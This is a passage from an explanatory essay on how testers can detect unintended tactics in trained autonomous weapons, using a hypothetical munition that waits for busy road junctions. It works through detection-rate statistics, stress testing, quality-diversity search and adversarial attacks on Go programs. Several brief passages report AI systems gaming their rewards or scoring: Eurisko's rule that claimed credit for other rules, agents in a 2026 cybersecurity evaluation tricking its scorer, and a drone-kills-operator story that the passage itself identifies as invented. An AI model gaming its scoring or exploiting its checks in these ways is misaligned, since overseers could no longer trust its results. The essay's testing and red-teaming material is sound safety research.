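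A tactic used this openly is among the easiest to catch. By contrast, the loitering munitions wait for a junction only when they are running low, and someone would notice the waiting only by plotting the strikes on a map. DARPA's programme manager also cautioned that the agent had won "in this limited environment", and the agency has since moved on to trials in real aircraft.

### Recent air-combat studies

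Air-combat researchers continue to report behaviour that nobody programmed, although it isn't always a surprise. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained simulated F-16s to fight in pairs beyond visual range. The main part of the reward compares angles, and a blue aircraft earns the maximum when it points straight at a red one that is pointing directly away. Two aircraft pointing straight at each other earn zero because the angles cancel out. An agent would therefore get no credit under this formula for the head-on position that Heron's agent exploited, which shows that one line of scoring can greatly affect the tactics an agent learns.

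The researchers summed the reward over the whole team, and the two aircraft learned to cooperate without being instructed to. Brazilian Air Force pilots who watched recordings of the fights recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The cooperation was emergent but hardly unexpected, because the researchers had chosen a team reward in the hope of aligning the aircraft with each other.

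In earlier trials, the researchers had rewarded each aircraft separately, for example for getting close to an opponent. The agents then pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The researchers noticed this during development, the earliest and cheapest stage to catch unwanted behaviour, and changed the reward. The episode takes up one sentence in the paper.

A weapons programme might well rely on something like the pilots' viewing session, in which they watched recorded fights and reported behaviour that they recognised. Experts are good at this, but it is less clear that they would notice a behaviour they had never seen, particularly an unremarkable one such as a delay of a few minutes. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The aircraft flew at a constant altitude and their opponents did not adapt, so the agents may have learned to beat one predictable enemy.

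People may notice more if they fight the agents themselves, because a pilot who has just lost to an unfamiliar manoeuvre has a strong reason to ask how it worked, which a lawyer reading a table of hit rates lacks. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected trained fighter agents to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulator, so that people can take part in the same battles. They list exploring new tactics among its uses.

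### Older and newer cases outside the military

The best-known civilian example is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment. Researchers trained two teams of simulated characters in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned points for staying out of sight, and seekers earned points for seeing a hider. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.

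The seekers then found a way round the locked ramps. The simulator let characters move a box while standing on it, so the seekers climbed onto one and rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not known this was possible. They noticed it during training, and it was easy to recognise once they watched the games, because the characters were gliding on boxes.

Eurisko also produced an example outside war games. During one run, Lenat saw that a newly created rule of thumb had reached a value of 999 on a scale that went up to 1,000. He examined it with some excitement but at first could not understand what it did. The rule did nothing useful. Johnson explains that it looked for the most highly valued ideas in the program and entered its own name as their creator, so it collected credit for other rules' work. Lenat caught it because the score was suspiciously good. The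 lawyer in the junction case had a similar clue, a record of no civilian harm at all, but was reassured by it.

Lenat also reports a useful surprise. Eurisko tried adding a quick preliminary check to its programming language's standard function for testing whether two things are equal. Lenat did not expect this to help, but it made the function faster because the language had a small bug, which its maintainers then fixed.

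In a far more serious case in 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated for days to trick its scoring system, going well outside the evaluation's intended limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports these findings from an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

### The drone that attacked its operator

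One of the most widely repeated stories about an unexpected tactic describes something that did not happen. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London about a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying air defences. In his account, the operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. News outlets around the world reported the story as fact.

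The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment, as Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reported. The story is therefore not evidence of what optimizing systems do or when people notice, because a person made up the tactic to illustrate a risk. The reasoning behind it is still sound enough, since a reward that counts only destroyed targets does make an operator's veto an obstacle to earning it.

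It may even mislead a reviewer about what to look for, because the munitions at the road junction never do anything as easy to notice in a test as a drone attacking its own operator.

### Why the list gives no detection rate

People noticed most of the real cases in simulation, during training or testing, which shows that at least some emergent strategies can be detected before use. Sometimes they found them just by reading the output every morning.

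The list includes only tactics that somebody noticed, so it cannot show that testing usually catches them. Testers will almost certainly notice a tactic that their tests reveal, but a tactic that tests miss gets onto the list only if something later exposes it. The list therefore under-represents missed tactics by an unknown amount.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose tests reveal a share d of all unexpected tactics, and suppose a share p of the tactics they miss eventually becomes public. If everything found in tests is published, the share of the public list that came from tests is

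d / (d + (1 − d) × p)

Imagine a list on which nine cases out of ten came from tests. Each row of the following table would produce exactly that list.

| Tactics that tests reveal | Missed tactics that later become public | Share of the list found in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | All of them | 90% |
| 50% | 1 in 9 | 90% |
| 20% | 1 in 36 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 in 81 | 90% |

We cannot tell from the list alone whether testing catches nine in ten tactics or one in ten. To find out, we would need to know how often missed tactics are discovered later, and nobody has that figure for weapons.

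There are reasons to think the chance of noticing such a tactic in the field is low. Suppose the junction tactic reached the field and a strike killed people on a bus. Investigators would find that the launcher was a valid target and that the munition hit it. They might well put the deaths down to bad luck, or to a commander's poor judgement about proportionality. Only someone who compared many strikes would see the pattern, and armed forces tend to keep such records secret. A weakness can stay hidden for a long time even in a game that anyone can study. Go programs had been beating the best human players for years before researchers found simple strategies that defeated one of the strongest programs.

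The list also leaves out tactics that developers caught but didn't publish. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping, which gives a program extra points along the way for behaviour that experts consider good, is prone to encouraging behaviour that nobody intended. Engineers who see this happen usually adjust the reward and carry on, as the Brazilian researchers did, and few write a paper about it. If many catches go unreported, testing works better than the list suggests. The two gaps skew the list in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

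The list is more informative about the kind of tactic that people catch. Box-riding characters, head-on gun attacks and a fleet of 96 armoured hulks all look strange to anyone watching. The rule that took credit for others' work looked good rather than strange, and Lenat found it because he checked why its score was so high. None of these cases involves a tactic that looked like ordinary competent performance and raised the score by a believable amount. Such tactics might be rare, or people might seldom notice them.

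Testers could measure their detection rate, rather than guess it from famous examples, by planting a known number of tactics. One team would train a tactic, such as waiting for junctions, into a weapon's software and give the software to a second team without telling them what to look for. If the second team found three of twenty tactics planted this way, a defence ministry would have a rough detection rate for its own methods. Planted tactics might be easier or harder to find than the ones that training produces by itself.

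## How much can a limited number of tests rule out?

Suppose the engineers in the road-junction case try to remove the tactic. They add buses and cars to the simulator, penalise strikes near them and retrain the munitions. In 1,000 simulated missions, the new policy never strikes at a busy junction. The lawyer wants to know whether the tactic is gone.

If the behaviour never appears in a set of tests, that result puts an upper limit on how often it can occur. Calculating the limit this way assumes that the testers would have recognised the behaviour and that the simulated missions are a fair sample of the real ones.

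### The limit after a clean record

Let p be the chance that the new policy strikes at a busy junction in any one mission. The chance that a single mission passes without such a strike is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent missions all do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

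(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean missions, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 2,000 real missions would result in an average of 6 strikes at busy junctions. The true rate may also be zero, and the tests cannot distinguish the two cases.

Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit. It means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty batches of 1,000 missions would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. To claim that, a tester would also need to have estimated, before the tests, how likely the retraining was to work.

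Lower limits require proportionally more missions. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the engineers need about 300,000 missions without the behaviour. If it occurs once, they need about 474,000 missions in total.

Common behaviour is much easier to find. The original tactic led to a strike at a junction in 29% of missions, so anyone who checked where the strikes fell in nine missions would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one at a junction.

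Carmakers use the same calculation. The standard ISO 21448 sets the distance that a test fleet must drive without a hazardous event. At 95% confidence, that distance is 3 divided by the acceptable rate of such events. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds the condition that the tests must sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous situations, including unknown ones, though nobody can directly check that a test route covers those.

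### Very rare failures

Engineers who certify aircraft faced this problem decades ago because they need extremely low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

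Driverless cars raise a less extreme version of the same problem. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to put acceptable bounds on their rates.

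Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about the most demanding requirements. Later writers often credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explaining that what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Rob Ashmore (2014) of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory likewise defends putting numbers on software reliability. He argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

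A weapons reviewer can probably accept a higher failure rate than an aircraft certifier. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, according to Littlewood and Strigini's first paper, because simple and conservative designs may be less able to survive enemy action. A force that plans 2,000 missions and wants at most a 2% chance of even one strike at a busy junction needs a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per mission. If a simulated mission takes ten seconds, the 300,000 clean missions would take five weeks on one computer and less than an hour on a thousand, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Live trials at ten flights a day would take 82 years, so the engineers have to rely on the simulator, which may have errors of its own.

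### Knowledge from before the tests

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Bayesian methods let them use what they already know. An assessor first states how likely various failure rates seem and then updates those beliefs as results come in. For an assessor who begins with no information, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the chance that a system with t failure-free hours behind it will complete another s hours without failing:

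t / (t + s)

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore one in two. The same formula works for missions. After 1,000 clean missions, the chance that the next 2,000 will all be clean is 1,000/3,000, or one in three.

Stronger starting beliefs can raise or lower the number of test miles required. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) recalculates RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death for assessors who already have some confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure of this needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The second figure is higher than RAND's because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated.

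The reduction in testing is justified only if there are good reasons for the initial confidence. For cars, these might include a simple backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop and can be verified by conventional means. A comparable backup for the munitions would be a few lines of ordinary code that forbid any dive inside a mapped town, whatever the trained policy outputs.

A developer's good record is weaker evidence. If a company has built eight weapons and all eight behaved acceptably, the 1993 paper's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives an assessor with no other information a 9 in 10 chance that the ninth will too. That may be too high, because the eight successes would include any weapon with a bad tactic that nobody noticed.

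### What testers fail to notice

A test is clean only if a rule or person, which software engineers call a test oracle, has correctly judged it to be clean. In the original junction case, the oracle checked that every munition had hit a launcher. It passed every strike at a junction, so the engineers could have run any number of missions without learning anything about the tactic.

Suppose the testers do better than that and notice 30% of the strikes at busy junctions. The chance that a mission contains such a strike and that they notice it is then 0.3 × p. Putting this in place of p in the earlier formula gives

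p ≈ 3 / (0.3 × n) = 10/n

| Clean simulated missions | Highest plausible rate if testers notice every case | Highest plausible rate if they notice 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

The limit after 1,000 apparently clean missions rises from 0.3% to about 1%, or about 20 strikes in 2,000 real missions. The engineers can bring it back to about 0.3% by running about three times as many tests.

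That works only if the testers miss cases at random, for example because they get tired. If they always recognise a strike in a town square and never recognise one at a rural crossroads, they might still notice 30% overall, but running more missions would not help them recognise the crossroads strikes. A detection rate from planted tactics has the same weakness. If the testers find three of twenty, each tactic might have had a 15% chance of discovery, or three might have been easy to find and the other seventeen impossible for that team to detect.

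Butler and Finelli pointed out that judging whether each answer is correct can take much longer than producing it. A person who spends two minutes on each of 300,000 recordings needs 10,000 hours, about five working years. A computer can check them all quickly, but only against rules that someone has thought to write. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article describes how, over twenty years, faster computers made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt now concerns the oracle (the means of judging whether each answer is correct) and the equipment that runs the tests.

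The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. A mission log that records a hit or a miss but not the location has a similar gap.

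### Kinds of behaviour not yet seen

The 3/n limit applies to a behaviour that testers named in advance. An emergent strategy is by definition one they didn't expect, and there may be many such strategies, each of them rare. If a policy had 1,000 odd habits, all equally likely, and showed one in each mission, testers would have seen about 632 of them after 1,000 missions. Each unseen habit would occur in only 0.1% of missions, well below the 0.3% limit, but together the unseen habits would appear in about 37% of future missions.

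Good-Turing estimation gives a figure for this combined risk. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The testers sort the missions into kinds according to what the weapon did, and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next mission shows a new kind is then approximately

(number of kinds seen once) / n

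If any one of the n missions had come last, it would have surprised the testers only if its kind occurred exactly once in the whole set. The share of missions for which this is true is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next mission will be a surprise. In the example of the 1,000 habits, about 368 would have appeared exactly once, which gives the correct figure of 37%.

If the retrained munitions show four kinds of behaviour exactly once each in 1,000 test missions, the estimated chance that another mission will show a kind the testers never saw is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. At that rate, about 8 of 2,000 real missions would show one. The figure is rough because, with slightly different luck, the testers might have counted two or seven kinds that appeared only once. The method also doesn't estimate how many of the 8 would be harmful.

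The result also depends heavily on how the testers define a kind of mission. If they sort missions only by what the munitions hit, they might find three kinds, each with hundreds of examples, and estimate the chance of a surprise at zero. If they record the exact second and position of every dive, no two missions will match, and the estimate will be 100%. Neither estimate is useful to the lawyer, although each is correct for the definition used.

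A useful definition separates missions that differ in legally relevant ways. For the munitions, those would include where a dive took place, how many people were nearby, and how long the group had waited. The testers should also fix the definition before they see the results, since a team under pressure could merge awkward cases until none was left. But someone has to think to record place and waiting time.

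Like the 3/n limit, the estimate assumes that the next mission comes from the same mix of situations as the tests and that the software has not changed. It is probably most useful as a warning. If testers still find new kinds of behaviour every few dozen missions, they have not run enough tests.

### Combinations of conditions

A behaviour may appear only when several conditions coincide. Suppose engineers describe each mission by 12 factors, such as the time of day, the weather, the amount of traffic and the number of munitions left, and allow 4 levels for each. This gives 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible situations. A thousand test missions can cover at most 0.006% of them. With 20 factors there would be about 1.1 trillion situations, and simulating each one once would take 35 years at 1,000 missions a second.

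Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests because it doesn't cover every complete combination of factors. In pairwise testing, engineers choose a set of missions in which every level of every factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Twelve factors with four levels each form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,056. Each mission covers 66 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen missions are enough. Three-way testing does the same for every set of three factors, and higher orders cover larger sets, but the number of tests grows rapidly with each order.

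Missions chosen at random also include most small combinations, as the following table shows for 1,000 missions in which all levels are equally likely.

| Factors that must coincide | Possible combinations | Share that 1,000 random missions include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,056 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 14,080 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 126,720 | 98% |
| 5 | 811,008 | 62% |
| 6 | 3,784,704 | 22% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 0.006% |

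Pairwise plans are therefore most valuable where each test is expensive, as in live trials. They are based on experience with ordinary software, in which most known faults appear when one or two factors take particular values. It is doubtful whether this pattern holds for a neural network, which may combine all its inputs in every decision.

The harm in the original junction case required about four conditions: few munitions left, a launcher still in view, a junction ahead and heavy traffic. A pairwise plan would have combined few munitions with heavy traffic at least once, but perhaps on a road with no junction. A four-way plan would have included the whole combination, but it would have required at least 256 missions. Even then, in one mission out of five the launcher would have disappeared under cover before it reached the junction, and the testers would have recorded an uneventful flight.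 They would therefore have needed to repeat each combination several times.

No plan of this kind covers a factor missing from the list, and civilian traffic was missing from the original simulator. The choice of levels can also hide a behaviour. If traffic is "none", "light", "medium" or "heavy", a behaviour triggered by a single stationary bus may not appear. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make the same criticism of tests for driverless cars, and add that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage measures how many situations testers tried, but not how often each occurs in use or how often the system fails in it.

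Spreading tests evenly over different situations is sometimes better than random sampling and sometimes worse. For example, if a bad tactic would appear in 0.1% of real missions, a random sample of 1,000 missions misses it 37% of the time. Engineers could instead divide the 1,000 missions equally among 20 types of situation, 50 to each. If the tactic occurs only in a type that makes up 1% of real missions, it appears in 10% of missions of that type, and the 50 tests almost certainly reveal it. If it occurs only in a type that makes up half of real missions, it appears in 0.2% of missions of that type, and the 50 tests miss it 90% of the time. A tester who doesn't know where the tactic occurs would be wise to do some of each, and can add methods that deliberately search for rare failures.

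### Tests that resemble one another

The formulas so far treat every mission as an independent trial, but simulated missions often have much in common. If the engineers fly 1,000 missions over 20 road maps, and whether the munitions misbehave depends entirely on the map, they have in effect run 20 tests. The limit on the share of maps that cause misbehavior is then about 14%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give.

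Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how much dependence between test results matters for the safety system of a nuclear power plant. Their model has one number for how often the system fails and another for how likely one failure is to follow another. In the extreme case, every test in a series has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate slightly worse than 1 in 10,000 would then pass the whole series about 99.99% of the time, whether the series had ten tests or ten million.

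They then considered an assessor who mostly believes that the tests are independent but has a slight doubt. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence, calculated as cautiously as possible, rises at first and then falls towards zero. This happens because the longer a perfect record gets, the more likely it is to have some explanation other than a reliable system. The tests may be too easy, or the oracle may be missing failures, and both were true in the original junction case. A lawyer who receives a record of 300,000 clean missions should therefore ask how the tests could have missed failures before being reassured by the number.

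### An enemy who adapts

Testers can reasonably sample weather from past records, because weather does not change in response to a weapon. An enemy that is losing launchers will change how it moves them and favour whatever seems to work, so the mix of situations in the tests will no longer match the mix in the war.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a weighted sum, which shows how much damage this can do:

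θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₖwₖ

Here θ₁ is the failure rate in the first type of situation, w₁ is the share of missions in which that situation occurs, and so on for all k types. Engineers can influence the failure rates by retraining, while the shares depend partly on what the enemy does.

Suppose that in 10 of the 1,000 clean missions, the group was down to its last two munitions and the launcher was driving in heavy traffic. The overall limit is 0.3%, but the limit for this situation, based on only ten clean runs, is 26% (from solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05). Now suppose launcher crews notice that the munitions are slower to attack when few are left. They put out wooden decoys to use up the first two, then drive into town with the morning traffic. If this happens in half of all missions, the highest plausible rate of strikes at busy junctions rises from 0.3% to about 13%, or from 6 to about 260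 in 2,000 missions. The crews would break the law by using the traffic as a shield, but the attacking force would still have duties to the people in it.

The crews can do this without understanding the software, just by noticing which launchers survive. Every munition carries the same policy, so a trick that works once will probably work again. Failures would then cluster, so the assumption of independence would fail too, not just the assumption of a fair sample.

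Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that it was unclear whether any proven method exists for testing systems that may respond differently each time to the same test. That is too pessimistic about the variation itself, since testers can repeat a test many times and count the results. He was more convincing when he warned that the place where a weapon is used may differ from where it was tested, and that adversaries can add new kinds of unpredictability.

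Testers can respond by setting a separate limit on how often the weapon misbehaves in each situation that an enemy could bring about, and reporting the highest limit to the lawyer. Setting a limit of 0.3% in each of 20 situations takes 20,000 clean missions, a number that a simulator can easily handle. Doing the same for all 16.8 million combinations of the 12 factors takes 16.8 billion missions, or more than five years on a thousand computers at ten seconds each. An enemy may also do something that none of the factors describes. The testers would have no clean runs in that situation, so their results would set no limit on how often the weapon misbehaves there.

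## Can testers search for a strategy they have not imagined?

Random missions reveal rare behaviour only by luck, which is why it takes about 300,000 clean ones to rule out a strike rate above 1 in 100,000. A search program can need far fewer. It uses the results of each simulated mission to identify situations that bring the weapon closer to failure, then tries more like them. Engineers developed most of these methods for aircraft, robots and driverless cars, where they have exposed failures that random testing missed, but someone always had to tell the program what counts as a failure.

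### Adaptive stress testing

In an ordinary simulation, the computer draws the weather, the sensor errors and other people's actions at random. In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses them and earns points when the system under test fails.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's instructions. Each simulated encounter received a score:

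score = bonus for a near-collision − miss distance if there was none + ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T

The miss distance is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest. The program can use it to distinguish a near miss from a wide one, and so improve its search before it has found any failures. The terms p₁ to p_T measure how likely the pilots' behaviour was at each step, and steer the search towards plausible failures. For example, a near-collision that requires ten events with a one-in-two chance each lowers the score by 6.9, while one that requires three events with a one-in-a-thousand chance each lowers it by 20.7.

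The program tried a sequence of up to 50 steps, added up the score and started again. It returned more often to openings that had scored well, but kept testing some that it had rarely tried. After 2,000 rounds it reported the best sequence it had found.

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in a comparison on two-aircraft encounters. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. ACAS X was safer overall than the system it replaced.

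In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to hold the same climb rate, so they flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw, but the search program found it without that information, using a simulator and a definition of a near-collision. This is good evidence that testers can find a way a system can fail without imagining it first.

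An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the other encounters may have contained no near-collision, or that the program may have missed one.

### Importance sampling and hostile traffic

Finding a failure does not tell a reviewer how often it will happen. Importance sampling can. Testers run dangerous situations much more often than they would occur in real use, then correct for this by giving each result a weight:

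weight = share of real missions with this situation / share of test missions with it

Suppose that in 1% of real missions, the loitering munitions are down to their last two while the launcher is in heavy traffic. The testers put this combination into half of their 1,000 simulated missions, so each of those 500 missions has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 25 of those 500 end in a strike at a busy junction and none of the other 975 missions do, the estimated rate in real use is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 1,000 missions would have a 61% chance of containing no such strike.

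In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this idea to test driverless cars. They began with data on how people drive, then trained the simulated drivers around the car to challenge it with dangerous manoeuvres. Their estimates of the car's safety remained unbiased because they could compare how often each manoeuvre occurred in the simulation with how often it occurs on real roads.

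Most driving is uneventful, so simulated drivers learn little from it. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle testing, the researchers therefore cut out long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept moments such as a driver running a red light. Their method made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also ran a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

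This would be harder for a weapons tester, because traffic counts can show how often a road is busy, but nobody has comparable data on what an enemy will do in the next war. The weights also cannot correct for a situation that the tests never include. And someone has to decide which moments are uneventful, and could easily cut the minutes that the munitions spend following a launcher without attacking.

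### Predicting failures from weaker versions

A program can learn little about failures without examples of them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found examples by studying earlier versions of the software being tested, which fail more often because they are only partly trained.

One of their systems controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. In the typical case, the finished version fell once in about 110,000 trials. The researchers used existing training records to train a second network to predict the risk of a fall, given the body's starting position and the stage of training. They then drew a batch of starting positions, ran the finished version from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell, which took about 33 trials. For a simulated racing car, this method cut the trials needed to find a crash from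 about 1,000 to 5.

The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike. An emergent engagement strategy may well be such a case, because it can take skill. An early version of the munitions might dive at launchers more or less at random and miss most of them, and only a well-trained version would learn to wait when few munitions are left. The predictor would then have many examples of missed launchers to learn from, but none involving junctions.

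The earlier versions and their records belong to the developer, so a state buying a finished weapon would have to ask for them in the contract.

### Collecting many kinds of failure

Quality-diversity search collects many different kinds of result, whereas a program that looks only for the worst case tends to return the same failure repeatedly. Testers divide all possible results into a grid of cells. For the munitions, the rows could be how long the group waited before diving and the columns how many people were nearby. The program runs a mission, finds the cell that matches its result, and keeps the mission if it is the most serious example in that cell so far. It then makes small changes to missions already in the grid and runs those. Over time the grid fills with different kinds of result, including some that testers would not have chosen to look for.

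*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) used this method on a trained team in a simulated eleven-a-side football game. It scored each situation by regret, the gap between the team's result and the result the best available play would have achieved. The search showed that the team was poor at finishing attacks and at handling the offside rule. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) adds that the method requires no training of its own and works on any type of agent, so it needs relatively few resources.

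Regret is an attractive measure because testers don't have to list the possible mistakes. But it would not have helped at the road junction, because waiting with the last two munitions is the best policy for the reward the engineers wrote and therefore has zero regret.

The most advanced recent example, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A program varied 25 numbers that describe the scene, such as the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. It proposed eight scenes at a time, ran the robot four times in each and recorded how often the robot failed. The strongest of the three models succeeded in 98% of its standard tasks, but in only 38% of trials in scenes that the search had found. A search for failures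 alone, without the grid, found less varied scenes, and the same model succeeded in 55% of trials in those. The 38% and 55% rates are for deliberately difficult scenes, not ordinary use.

The researchers built the grid by sorting scenes according to the activity inside the robot's own network at the start of each run, rather than by labels they chose, such as "dim light" or "crowded table". A scene counted as new if the network responded to it in a new way. This is the most interesting part for weapons testing, because testers who used the method on the munitions would not have to think of recording waiting times or junctions. However, the grid's two measurements captured only about half of the variation in that activity, and the program still needed data on whether each run had succeeded.

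The basic search is hard to improve. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) tried to speed it up by building more often on the candidates that seemed most likely to produce lasting additions to the collection. A moderate preference for these candidates did no better than choosing at random, and a strong preference did worse.

### What self-play missed in Go

A developer might argue that the search already happened during training. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so each version has to cope with the tactics of an equally good opponent. After millions of games, one might expect few weaknesses to remain.

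The board game Go is a favourable test of this argument because its rules are fixed, players can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs are far stronger than people. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that the leading professional, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he became the first player to win an official game against KataGo, the strongest freely available program, in July 2026.

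Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had by then shown how to beat KataGo almost every time. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Their first adversary tricked a version that did not look ahead into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against a version that examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play well above human level, and 72% against one that examined 10 million. Yet the adversary played so badly in general that amateurs could beat it.

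KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of each game, often until one move before it lost the ring. People had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. After the adversary exposed it, a Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

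KataGo's developer and other researchers have tried to repair the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several repairs by training new adversaries against them. The research group FAR.AI calls these defences incomplete in *Beyond the Board*, its summary of that work.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
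|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on some ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More training of the same kind (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further training, with newer attacks added (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some adversaries trained for longer than others. Each repair increased the resources an attack needed, and the program that went through nine rounds could beat all the earlier adversaries, but it still lost to new ones. Most of these used another version of the ring. A person who knows the trick can defend against all these versions about equally well, while the program had to learn them almost one by one.

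The retrained munitions could still have the same problem. They might wait for launchers to slow down at a level crossing or in a fuel queue, instead of waiting for a busy junction. A test for busy junctions would not detect this. The testers should therefore run a new search after every repair, instead of repeating the one that found the original problem.

Training a new opponent against a frozen policy is still a standard way to measure robustness. *GARIP* (2026) used it to compare self-play methods and found that a steadier form of self-play was harder to exploit in five of six games, but plain self-play was best in the sixth. *GARIP* also notes that in some games a policy can look robust just because it is passive. Similarly, a group of munitions that rarely attacks would pass many safety tests.

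More recent work on language models is encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attacking and defending models trained together at large scale, and the defenders became steadily better at resisting attacks in separate tests. They improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that had stopped learning. But doing well in separate tests is easier than withstanding a new attacker trained specifically to beat the finished model, which the Go programs failed to do.

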